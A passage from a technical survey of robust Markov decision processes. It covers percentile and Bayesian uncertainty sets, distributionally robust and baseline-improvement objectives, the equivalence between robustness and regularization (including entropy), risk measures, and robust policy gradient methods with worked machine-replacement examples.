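where $\tilde P$ is a random kernel drawn from the posterior distribution, which combines a prior with the data. Setting $\delta=0.5$ would maximize the median return, and $\delta=0$ the worst case.

With 11 breakdowns in 55 fast runs of the machine, 44 in 877 slow runs and the same uniform prior as before, running slow earns at least about 80.4 with probability 95%, and running fast at least about 78.5. Running slow still has the higher lower bound, which is now 2.4 above the 77.98 from the confidence region. Part of that gain comes from bounding one policy at a time, and part from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the posterior.

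The calculation is easy with two policies but not in general. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. If the transitions are known and the uncertain rewards are normally distributed, the return of any policy is also normally distributed. Its percentile is then the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and finding the best policy is a convex problem. With uncertain transitions the problem is NP-hard. Mixed-integer programs can find exact solutions for a finite list of models, but according to Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, they had been limited to small processes before that paper.

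A robust process can approximate the percentile problem, and the approximation improves as the set shrinks, provided that the promise stays valid.

### Sets fitted to beliefs and to values

Petrik and Russell's Bayesian method draws many kernels from the posterior and measures the $L_1$ distance of each next-state distribution from the posterior mean. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the radius is the smallest distance that covers all but a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws. One of their examples has three states, one action and ten observed transitions. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding formula gives a radius of 1.05, which lets the adversary move about half of the probability, while the Bayesian radius is about 0.6.

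Their second method, RSVF, drops the requirement that the set contain the true kernel. If the value function $v$ were known, a single pessimistic distribution per state and action would do, namely any $p$ for which $p\cdot v$ is no higher than a low percentile of the posterior expected value. But the value function depends on the set, so the method goes back and forth:

1. For each value function collected so far, compute that low percentile for every state and action.
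2. Build the smallest $L_1$ ball that contains at least one sufficiently pessimistic distribution for each of these value functions.
3. Solve the robust process. If the current balls are also pessimistic enough for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the collection and repeat.

The loop may never stop, in which case the method falls back on the Bayesian radii wherever the check fails.

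In an experiment with one action leading to five states worth 1 to 5, Petrik and Russell simulated 200 datasets of each size and asked for 95% confidence. The guarantees from Hoeffding and Bayesian sets never failed, so they were more conservative than necessary. RSVF's guarantees failed about 5% of the time, as intended, and were the tightest. In two full decision problems, RSVF again gave the tightest guarantees, but no method's guarantees ever failed, so even RSVF was too conservative there. The Bayesian radii helped little on a problem with an uninformative prior and much more on a population growth model with an informative prior. The simulations mostly favor the Bayesian methods, whose guarantees would weaken if the prior were wrong.

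Behzadian and colleagues still use sets that contain the true kernel, but change their shape. They prove that the loss relative to the best percentile policy depends on the set's span, the difference between the highest and lowest expected next-state value that the set allows. Probability errors on states of average value hardly affect the span. Their method therefore uses weighted norms that restrict errors more tightly on states of unusually high or low value, then recomputes the radius to restore the confidence level.

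They tested it at 95% confidence on five problems: a small benchmark called RiverSwim, replacing a deteriorating machine, controlling a growing population, managing inventory, and balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives the gap between the best return on the average model and the guaranteed return, divided by the absolute value of that best return.

| Set | RiverSwim | Machine | Population | Inventory | Cart-pole |
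|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, plain $L_1$ | 0.60 | 1.56 | 5.24 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian, weighted $L_1$ | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Frequentist, plain $L_1$ | 0.80 | 5.83 | 5.66 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Frequentist, weighted $L_1$ | 0.53 | 1.05 | 5.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

When the best average return is positive, a gap of 1 means that the method guarantees nothing. Plain frequentist sets have gaps at or near 1 on all five problems. Across the comparisons, the weights cut the gap by a factor of 2.8 on average in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. However, the frequentist theorem requires weights that don't depend on the data used for the radius, and the experiments used the same data for both. The gaps are also based on guaranteed returns, and the policy's actual return may be much higher.

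In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) argue that even Bayesian regions are often larger than necessary. Their algorithm builds no explicit set. It replaces the worst case in the dynamic programming step with the value at risk, a low percentile of the uncertain outcome. They report that this amounts to using much smaller sets and gives less conservative policies.

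### Distributions over models

A single uncertainty set treats all its members alike and everything outside it as impossible. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) instead uses several nested sets $O_1\subset O_2\subset\dots\subset O_k$ and requires the true parameters to lie in $O_i$ with probability at least $\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_k=1$. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over models meeting these requirements, and the policy maximizes the expected return under the worst such distribution.

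This reduces to an ordinary robust process. If the parameters in different states are independent and each visit to a state counts as a new draw, the expected return depends only on the average kernel. The adversary puts as little probability as it may into the inner sets, so the worst-case expected next-state value for an action is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\alpha_i-\alpha_{i-1})\min_{p\in O_i}p\cdot v,\qquad\alpha_0=0.$$

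Suppose the machine's breakdown probabilities are certain to be at most 0.4 for fast and 0.1 for slow. Suppose also that, with probability at least one half, they are at most 0.3 and 0.075. The worst-case averages are then 0.35 for fast and 0.0875 for slow, and the guarantee for slow rises from 77.98 to 78.79.

The guarantee depends on the outermost set. If the limits 0.4 and 0.1 hold only with probability 95%, the adversary may set the breakdown probability to 1 in the remaining 5%. The worst average for slow is then 0.1325, and its guarantee drops to 75.94. An ordinary 95% set leaves out that 5%. Unlike the guarantee from an ordinary set, this one concerns an average over models, and a breakdown probability that is unknown but constant doesn't average out over repeated visits.

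Nested sets describe only single-peaked beliefs well. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, also allow disjoint sets and constraints on means and variances. They report better results than the nominal, robust and nested-set policies on a machine replacement problem and a path-planning problem.

### Improving on a policy already in use

A firm or hospital usually has a policy in place and wants to know whether a new one would do better. The standard test compares the new policy's lowest return over the uncertainty set with the old policy's highest. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh show that this test can reject a policy that is better under every model in the set. In their example, both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 more on the way there. The new policy therefore returns 11 or −9,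 and the old one 10 or −10. The test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, and it would also reject the old policy compared with itself because −10 is less than 10.

They propose comparing the two policies on the same kernel:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big],$$

where $\pi_B$ is the policy in use, called the baseline. Keeping the baseline scores 0, so the maximum is never negative. The solution is therefore at least as good as the baseline whenever the set contains the true kernel.

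The new objective can reverse the robust choice. Suppose the operator already runs the machine fast, and the $L_1$ ball allows breakdown probabilities from 0 to 0.4 for fast and from 0 to 0.1 for slow. The max-min policy is to switch to slow. The new objective keeps the operator on fast, because if fast never breaks the machine, it earns 100, and slow could earn 22.02 less. Which objective is right depends on whether the operator would rather avoid a low return or avoid doing worse than the current policy.

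Optimizing the new objective is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, because the adversary must use the same kernel for both policies. The best policy may also have to randomize, because each of two changes may help under only one of the possible kernels, as in the example of the two suppliers.

Petrik and colleagues therefore simplify the problem by assuming that the transitions under the baseline's own actions are known exactly. This makes the baseline's return a constant and leaves an ordinary robust Markov decision process. The assumption is reasonable if the data come from years of running the baseline, but the formal guarantee no longer holds if the estimates of those transitions are wrong.

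They tested the shortcut on a model of customers using a website, averaging over 40 runs. With few samples, it did significantly better than the other methods because it changed the baseline only where the model was accurate. The policy that trusted the estimated model could be significantly worse than the baseline. In a second test, on buying and selling electricity with a battery, the shortcut gave the best result in most cases, though each figure averages only five runs. The physics of the battery was known, so only the transitions between ten price levels were uncertain, rather than the transitions from 1,000 state-action pairs. This greatly reduced the number of samples needed for a good policy.

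## Robustness rewritten as regularization

Several of the worst-case formulas above have the same form, a nominal value minus a penalty. In machine learning, adding a penalty to an objective is called regularization. Reinforcement learning algorithms often penalize policies that randomize too little, usually to encourage exploration or stabilize learning. If the penalized value equals the worst-case value over some uncertainty set, an algorithm can plan against the adversary without computing the adversary's choice.

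### The penalty for a norm ball

Suppose the adversary may change a vector $\bar x$ to $\bar x+d$, where the norm $\|d\|$ is at most $\rho$, and wants to make $\sum_i(\bar x_i+d_i)v_i$ small. The dual norm $\|v\|_*$ is defined as the largest value that $\sum_i d_iv_i$ can take when $\|d\|\le1$. A ball that contains $d$ also contains $-d$, so the smallest value over the ball of radius $\rho$ is $-\rho\|v\|_*$, and

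$$\min_{\|d\|\le\rho}\sum_i(\bar x_i+d_i)\,v_i=\sum_i\bar x_iv_i-\rho\,\|v\|_*.$$

The $L_2$ norm is its own dual, and $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are dual to each other.

If $\bar x$ is a next-state distribution, the entries of $d$ must also sum to zero. Subtracting a constant $\omega$ from every entry of $v$ then leaves the product of $d$ and $v$ unchanged, and the penalty becomes $\rho\,\kappa(v)$ with $\kappa(v)=\min_\omega\|v-\omega\|_*$. This is the small-radius formula of Kumar and colleagues from the section on shapes of uncertainty set. For an $L_1$ ball, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, so the best $\omega$ is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, and $\kappa(v)$ is half their difference. With next-state values of 10, 6 and 0, subtracting 5 leaves 5, 1 and −5. A radius of 0.2 therefore gives a penalty of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, the same drop from 6.8 to 5.8 that the sorting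 method gave earlier.

Without the condition that $d$ sums to zero, the penalty would be 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, because the adversary could take 0.2 of the probability from the best state without adding it to another, leaving a "distribution" that sums to 0.8. The size of this error depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If every value were higher by 100, the uncorrected penalty would be 22, while the correct one would still be 1.0.

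### Uncertain rewards as a penalty on the policy

Now suppose that the transitions are known and that the vector of rewards in state $s$ may lie anywhere within $L_2$ distance $\alpha_s$ of the nominal rewards $\bar r(s,\cdot)$. The expected reward is a sum over actions with the policy's probabilities as coefficients, so the identity applies with $\pi_s=\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ in place of $v$. The worst case is

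$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\bar r(s,a)-\alpha_s\,\|\pi_s\|_2 .$$

The norm $\|\pi_s\|_2$ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt m$ if it chooses uniformly among $m$ actions. The penalty therefore favours randomizing. For example, if two actions give rewards of 10 and 8.5 in a one-off decision and the radius is 3, always taking the better one guarantees an expected reward of 7, while taking it with probability 0.69 guarantees 7.27. If each reward instead has its own interval, the dual norm is $L_1$, which equals 1 for every policy, so there is no reason to randomize.

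Derman, Geist and Mannor proved the general version in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021). For reward sets that are separate for each state, the penalty in a state is the most the adversary can reduce the expected reward there. They conclude that policy iteration converges as fast on such a problem as on an ordinary MDP.

Reward uncertainty is easy to handle because a policy's return is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément explains that the return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. The problem therefore stays easy even when the rewards in different states are linked. If the uncertainty set is a finite list of complete reward tables, a single linear program finds the best stationary policy. If the transitions are uncertain too, finding that policy for a finite list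 of complete models is NP-hard, as shown in the section on shared uncertainty.

The best guarantee can depend on whether the operator sees the rewards. Suppose there is one state with two actions. One gives reward 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but we can't tell from the data which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing each action with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected return of 5. An operator who sees the first reward then knows which action is better and can guarantee 9.5. Adding all mixtures of the two reward tables to the uncertainty set brings the guarantee back to 5, just as mixtures removed the advantage of memory for a list of two transition models. For convex sets such as balls, the penalty gives the right answer whether or not the operator sees the rewards.

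### Uncertain transitions as a penalty on the value function

Let the adversary add a table of errors $D(s',a)$ to the transition probabilities out of state $s$, and let the square root of the sum of squared errors be at most $\beta_s$. The effect on the expected discounted next value is $\gamma\sum_{a,s'}D(s',a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,v(s')$. This is again linear, now with coefficients $\pi(a\mid s)\,v(s')$, and the $L_2$ norm of a table of products is the product of the two norms. Adding the reward penalty gives the twice regularized operator for a fixed policy:

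$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]-\|\pi_s\|_2\,\big(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\|v\|_2\big).$$

"Twice" refers to the penalties on the policy and on the value function. If each action has its own radii, the policy norm disappears and each action has its own deduction, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

This operator omits the condition that errors sum to zero. Kumar and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, because some members of the uncertainty set are not transition kernels. Their correction replaces $\|v\|_2$ with $\kappa(v)$, and the difference can be large. For the machine, always running fast has nominal values of 84.75 and 76.27 in the two states, so $\|v\|_2$ is 114.0, but $\kappa(v)$ for the $L_2$ norm is only 5.99. With a radius of 0.05, the operator above subtracts 5.13 from the value at each step, while the corrected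 one subtracts 0.27.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), the longer journal version, needs two limits on the radius $\beta_s$ for the method to work. One is that $\gamma(1+\beta_s\sqrt n)$ must stay below 1, where $n$ is the number of states. Otherwise the penalty can magnify errors, because $\|v\|_2$ can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the largest absolute value in $v$. With 25 states and a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta_s$ must be less than 0.022.

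The other limit ensures that a higher value function never produces a lower update, which could otherwise happen because the penalty grows with $v$. Derman and colleagues state this limit as a minimum over pairs of nonnegative vectors of length 1 and say that its meaning is unclear. The minimum equals the smallest nominal probability of any next state after any action in $s$, because the entries of such a vector sum to at least 1 and vectors with a single nonzero entry pick out individual probabilities. The condition therefore allows no transition uncertainty in any state from which some other state is unreachable in one step. Almost every grid world has such states, including the ones in their own experiments. The condition is sufficient, so the method may still work there, but the proof does not apply.

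Designers usually give the policy penalty the same weight in every state. In the robust version the weight is $\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\kappa(v)$, which, as Kumar and colleagues point out, differs between states. It also depends on the value function. If only the rewards are uncertain, a constant weight corresponds to a fixed uncertainty set. If only the transitions are uncertain, a constant weight $\lambda$ corresponds to a radius of $\lambda/(\gamma\kappa(v))$, which is unknown until the problem is solved. Doubling all rewards doubles $\kappa(v)$, so the same weight then protects against transition errors only half as large. The set that the final policy is robust to can be computed afterwards, but it may differ greatly from the range of errors one would estimate from the data.

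### How much time the penalty saves

Derman and colleagues compared three versions of each algorithm: the ordinary one, the twice regularized one, and a robust one that solves the adversary's problem numerically at every update. The algorithms included modified policy iteration, which alternates one improvement step with a fixed number of evaluation sweeps, and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from observed transitions. The planning tests used a grid of 25 cells.

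| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularized | Robust, numerical solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Modified policy iteration, 1 sweep per round | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| Modified policy iteration, 4 sweeps per round | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |
| One Q-learning update, table of values | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One Q-learning update, neural network, pole-balancing task | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

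In policy evaluation, the regularized and robust versions returned the same values, as the theory predicts, and the regularized version was 2,740 times faster. With a neural network, the speedup was only about nine times.

Kumar and colleagues report even larger slowdowns for value iteration. With 100 states, 20 actions and separate $L_1$ balls for each state and action, a linear programming solver took 16,714 times as long as ordinary value iteration. With one $L_1$ budget per state and 50 states, it took 4.9 million times as long. Their closed formulas add little time to an ordinary sweep.

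These figures overstate the advantage because general-purpose solvers are a weak baseline. The sorting method for $L_1$ balls also avoids the solver, and it stays exact when some probabilities reach zero. The penalty is most useful when sorting is impractical too, for instance because there are too many states to list. An algorithm can estimate the norm of the value function from a sample of states, as Derman and colleagues do in their neural network version.

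### Entropy and changed rewards

The most common policy penalty in reinforcement learning uses entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy methods add the entropy at each step to the reward. In a single state, this is the same as planning for the worst reward in a particular set.

Let $r(a)$ be the nominal rewards and $\tilde r(a)$ the actual ones, and give the adversary a budget $\epsilon$ for the log-sum-exp of the reductions:

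$$\log\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-\tilde r(a)}\le\epsilon .$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Therefore

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{e^{\,r(a)-\tilde r(a)}}{\pi(a)}\;\le\;\log\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-\tilde r(a)}\;\le\;\epsilon .$$

The left-hand side equals the expected reduction $\sum_a\pi(a)[r(a)-\tilde r(a)]$ plus $H(\pi)$, so the expected reduction is at most $\epsilon-H(\pi)$. The adversary attains this by setting $\tilde r(a)=r(a)-\log\pi(a)-\epsilon$. (For an action that the policy never takes, this is a limit.) Hence

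$$\min_{\tilde r}\sum_a\pi(a)\,\tilde r(a)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+H(\pi)-\epsilon .$$

Since $\epsilon$ is a constant, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy has the best guarantee. With two actions, the nominal rewards belong to the set only if $\epsilon$ is at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If the actions have nominal rewards of 1 and 0 and $\epsilon=\log 2$, always taking the better action guarantees an expected reward of 0.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes it with probability 0.73 and guarantees 0.62.

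Within this set, the adversary can lower one action's reward by almost 0.69 only by raising the other's by a very large amount, and it can't lower both at once. Entropy therefore protects against errors in the actions' relative rewards. Weighting the entropy by $\tau$ divides the reductions by $\tau$ inside the exponential, so a larger $\tau$ gives a larger set.

If the transitions are known and every state has the same budget, the argument applies at each step, so the worst-case return is the ordinary return plus the discounted entropy minus $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) established a link of this kind between maximum-entropy methods and robustness to changed rewards.

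The argument is not specific to entropy. For a convex penalty $\Omega(\pi)$ on the policy in one state, define the conjugate $\Omega^*(y)=\max_\pi\big[\sum_a\pi(a)y(a)-\Omega(\pi)\big]$. Convex duality then gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\Omega(\pi)=\min_{y:\,\Omega^*(y)\le0}\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-y(a)\big].$$

Under mild conditions, every convex policy penalty is equivalent to robustness against a set of reward reductions $y$. For example, penalizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy $b$ protects against all reductions with $\sum_a b(a)e^{y(a)}\le1$.

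Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka proved a general duality between regularization and uncertain rewards in *Regularized policies are reward robust* (2021). The paper also covers soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. Their penalty applies to how often the policy visits each state and action. Derman and colleagues object that this does not lead to a Bellman equation and leaves the relation to ordinary policy penalties unclear.

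Derman and colleagues instead give a reward set for each state and action that reproduces the entropy penalty. In this set, the reward of action $a$ changes by at least $\log(1/\pi(a))$. The set depends on the policy, so it doesn't describe a fixed range of possible environments. The change is also never negative, so even the "worst" reward is at least as high as the nominal one. The log-sum-exp set gives the same penalty up to a constant and is the same for every policy, so it is probably the better way to understand what entropy does.

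### Entropy and changed transitions

Haarnoja and co-authors reported in 2018 that maximum-entropy policies cope well with outside disturbances, which often change the transitions rather than the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine's result is weaker for transitions, where the maximum-entropy objective gives only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and only for particular uncertainty sets. A policy that maximizes this bound may be far from the best robust policy. Derman and colleagues add that Eysenbach and Levine treat changes in the rewards and in the transitions separately, so their analysis does not cover simultaneous changes in both.

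Entropy regularization may not account for the relevant uncertainty, as the machine example shows. Suppose a broken machine also gives the operator two choices, with identical effects, so that the working and broken states allow the same entropy. Running fast earns 1.5 more than running slow and raises the breakdown probability by 0.15. A breakdown delays production by one step, which lowers the value by at most 10, so the extra risk lowers it by at most 0.9 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.35, less than the 1.5 gained. The best policy under the nominal model therefore runs the machine fast more than half of the time, whatever the weight on entropy.

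If the breakdown probabilities can be as high as 0.4 and 0.1, such a policy guarantees less than 75.51, while always running slow guarantees 77.98. No value of the entropy weight leads to the robust choice. The entropy term depends only on the policy, so it can't reflect that, given the data, fast is more uncertain than slow.

### Risk aversion

A risk measure assigns a single number to a random return. It is coherent if it meets four conditions: a return at least as high as another in every outcome never gets a lower number, adding a fixed amount to a return adds the same amount to its number, doubling a return doubles its number, and a weighted average of two returns gets at least the same weighted average of their numbers. Grand-Clément recalls a classical theorem that, with finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure is the lowest expected value over some convex set of distributions.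 The adversary's problem also minimizes an expected value over a set of distributions.

The conditional value at risk at level $\lambda$ is the average over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. Its uncertainty set contains the distributions that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of $1/\lambda$. For example, if the outcomes 10, 6 and 0 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the worst half consists of all the 0s and 6s, which average 3.6. An adversary who may double any probability puts 0.4 on the 0 and 0.6 on the 6, which also gives 3.6. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $-\log\lambda$ corresponds in the same way to the entropic value at risk.

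Applying a coherent risk measure at every step to the immediate reward plus the value of the next state gives exactly the robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set. The same robust value can therefore describe a decision maker who cares only about averages but does not know the model, or one who knows the model but dislikes risk. The interpretation matters when choosing the set's radius, because more data reduces uncertainty about the model but not the randomness of a known process.

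Applying a risk measure at each step is not the same as applying it to the total return. Suppose two independent fair coin flips each give a reward of 1 or 0, and the measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Applied to the total, the measure gives 0.5, because the worst half consists of totals of 0 and 1 in equal parts. Applied at each step, it gives 0, because the worst half of each flip has a reward of 0.

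The step-by-step value can also be higher than the value of the total return. Suppose the process fails in the first step with probability 1/4 and yields no reward. Otherwise, the second step yields 0 with probability 1/3 and 10 with probability 2/3. The total return is then 0 with probability 1/2, so its worst half averages 0. The step-by-step version first assigns 3.33 to reaching the second step, and the worst half of the first step then averages 1.67. Shapiro notes in *Rectangular sets of probability measures* that neither version bounds the other in general. A robust value from sa-rectangular sets is therefore not a lower bound on the average return over the worst half of whole runs. Grand-Clément shows that measuring the whole return corresponds to a set that limits how far the probability of an entire path may rise, which links the adversary's choices across states and periods.

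Shapiro also shows that this conflict is hard to avoid. When there are finitely many equally likely scenarios, an uncertainty set that treats them all alike can be rectangular only if the risk measure it defines is the average or the worst outcome.

Exponential utility avoids the conflict because it is not coherent. Instead of limiting the adversary to a ball, one can charge it a price $\lambda$ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence. By the derivation for KL balls, the worst case is then

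$$\min_p\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\Big\}=-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the guaranteed payment that a person with utility $-e^{-x/\lambda}$ would accept in place of the random outcome. With the outcomes above and $\lambda=20$, this payment is 6.42, compared with an average outcome of 6.8. A small $\lambda$ means strong risk aversion and a small penalty on the adversary for changing the model.

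The uncertainty set that corresponds to a fixed penalty $\lambda$ on divergence depends on the scale of the outcomes. At $\lambda=20$ the adversary chooses a distribution with divergence 0.02 from the nominal one, but if all the outcomes were twice as large, it would choose one with divergence 0.085.

The divergence between two distributions over whole paths is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so penalizing the adversary at each step gives the same result as applying the exponential measure to the whole return, at least without discounting. The same equivalence underlies risk-sensitive control of linear systems with quadratic costs. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the penalty coefficient $t$ steps ahead is $\lambda/\gamma^t$, so the decision maker becomes less averse to risk over time, and the best policy generally depends on elapsed time as well as on the state. At $\gamma=0.9$,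 risk aversion falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 22 steps.

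## Policy gradient methods and when they reach the best robust policy

Value iteration and policy iteration store a value for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Policy gradient methods instead describe the policy by parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly take small steps in the direction that raises the return fastest. They need no Bellman equation, so they are also attractive for uncertainty sets that link the states. Most of the theory concerns the simplest version, in which the parameters are the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$.

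### The slope of the robust return

Let $F(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U}R(\pi,P)$ be the robust value of a stationary policy. Gradient ascent works best on smooth, concave functions, but $F$ is generally neither smooth nor concave.

The machine from the first section shows that the guarantee need not be concave in the policy. If the operator runs it fast with probability $x$, the guarantee is $(8.5+1.5x)/(0.109+0.027x)$. At $x=\tfrac12$ this is 75.51, which is below 75.76, the average of the guarantees at $x=0$ and $x=1$. A concave function is never lower at the midpoint than the average of its endpoint values. The guarantee curves because $x$ affects both the reward per working period and the number of working periods.

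The objective is not smooth because the adversary can change the kernel as the policy changes. In the two-supplier example, an operator who orders from the first supplier with probability $x$ has a worst-case delivery probability of $\min(x,1-x)$. Its slope jumps from 1 to −1 at the best policy, $x=\tfrac12$, where the worst-case kernel changes.

Away from such kinks, the gradient is easy to write down. For a fixed kernel, the policy gradient theorem gives

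$$\frac{\partial R(\pi,P)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=d^{\pi,P}(s)\,Q^{\pi,P}(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, and $Q^{\pi,P}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. If $P$ is the only worst-case kernel for $\pi$, the gradient of $F$ is this same expression with $P$ held fixed. The worst-case kernel may move as the policy changes, but $P$ already minimizes the return, so the move has no first-order effect (Danskin's theorem). If several kernels tie for the worst, each has its own gradient. Any weighted average of these gradients is a subgradient, and a method may step along any of them.

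Both $d$ and $Q$ must come from the worst-case kernel. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that an earlier method for problems with safety constraints mistakenly used ordinary action values. In the machine example, this mistake reverses the step. For an operator who always runs the machine fast, raising the probability of running fast increases the nominal return at a rate of 3.02 but lowers the guarantee at a rate of 3.57.

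A projected gradient step adds a multiple of the gradient to the action probabilities and then takes the nearest valid distribution. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of running fast falls from 1 to 0.82, 0.63, 0.42, 0.19 and then 0, the robust choice, where it stays.

### Gradient dominance

On a function that is not concave, small uphill steps may end on a lower peak. Ordinary Markov decision processes avoid this problem because they satisfy gradient dominance, which means that a policy's distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement that its gradient promises. If the process starts in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, then for every policy $\pi$ and an optimal policy $\pi^*$,

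$$R(\pi^*,P)-R(\pi,P)\;\le\;D\,\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\frac{\partial R(\pi,P)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad D=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. The gap on the left equals $\sum_s d^{\pi^*,P}(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\,[Q^{\pi,P}(s,a)-v^{\pi,P}(s)]$, the one-step gains from using $\pi^*$ instead of $\pi$, added up over the states that $\pi^*$ visits.
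2. In each state, the average gain is at most the gain from the best single action, which is never negative.
3. Since $d^{\pi^*,P}(s)\le 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $d^{\pi,P}(s)\ge\mu(s)$, replacing the visits of $\pi^*$ with those of $\pi$ raises the bound by at most the factor $D$. The result is $D$ times the maximum on the right, because the best $\pi'$ puts all probability on the best action in every state.

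The starting distribution must give every state some probability. Otherwise the policy may never visit some states, and the gradient there is zero even if the policy acts badly in them. The constant $D$ can also be large. With 100 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, it is 1,000, so when the gradient predicts a possible improvement of 0.001, the bound still allows a gap of 1 from the best robust policy.

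Now let $P$ be a worst-case kernel for $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best robust policy. Then $F(\pi)=R(\pi,P)$ and $F(\pi^*)\le R(\pi^*,P)$, so the bound above also limits $F(\pi^*)-F(\pi)$. If $P$ is the only worst-case kernel, this completes the argument. If several kernels tie, each kernel's gradient gives a direction of improvement, but an average of these gradients may give none.

### The double-loop method

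The method in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) alternates between updating the adversary and updating the policy.

1. The inner loop holds the policy $\pi_t$ fixed and searches for a kernel $P_t$ whose return is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the worst case, so that $R(\pi_t,P_t)\le F(\pi_t)+\epsilon_t$.
2. The outer loop computes the policy gradient on $P_t$ and takes one projected step.
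3. The tolerance tightens, and the next round begins with the new policy.

For rectangular convex sets, the inner loop can also use gradient steps. The derivative of the return with respect to $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is $\gamma\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,v(s')$. Each step therefore moves probability towards less valuable next states, mostly at state-action pairs the policy uses often, and then projects the result back onto the uncertainty set. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps.

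A loose tolerance in the inner loop saves work in early rounds, as in partial policy iteration, but it can lead to the wrong policy update. Suppose the operator always runs the machine fast and the tolerance is 5. The inner loop may then stop at breakdown probabilities of 0.31 for fast and 0.1 for slow, because running fast earns 78.19 there, which is within 5 of the worst case of 73.53. Running slow earns only 77.98 on that kernel, so the operator keeps running fast. With any tolerance below 4.45, running slow earns more than running fast on every kernel the inner loop can return.

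The policy and the adversary could instead take turns making one step each, which needs less computation per round. But taking turns can cycle when each side replies with its best choice, as in the example of the two suppliers. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a successor to the double-loop method, keeps the two loops because they are conceptually clearer and perform well in practice. It also covers softmax policies, which make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, and claims the first global convergence guarantee for them.

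The 2022 guarantee for the outer loop combines two results. Standard theory ensures that, after $T$ steps of size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, at least one of the policies visited is close to a point with a subgradient of order $T^{-1/4}$, where small changes would barely improve the return. Gradient dominance then bounds the gap between that policy's robust return and the best one by the same order. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ outer steps, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that this rate holds for every compact uncertainty set, but that claim turned out to be wrong.

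### Contamination sets, norm balls and mirror descent

Wang and Zou study contamination sets, where the adversary intervenes with probability $\rho$ and then always moves the agent to the state with the lowest value. The policy gradient therefore combines state visits from the normal start with state visits from a start in that lowest-value state, and one can estimate both using a simulator of the nominal model.

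The return has a kink wherever two states tie for least valuable. Wang and Zou prove that subgradient steps still reach the best policy in the limit. To get a rate, they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation,

$$\min_s v(s)\approx-\frac1\sigma\log\sum_s e^{-\sigma v(s)},$$

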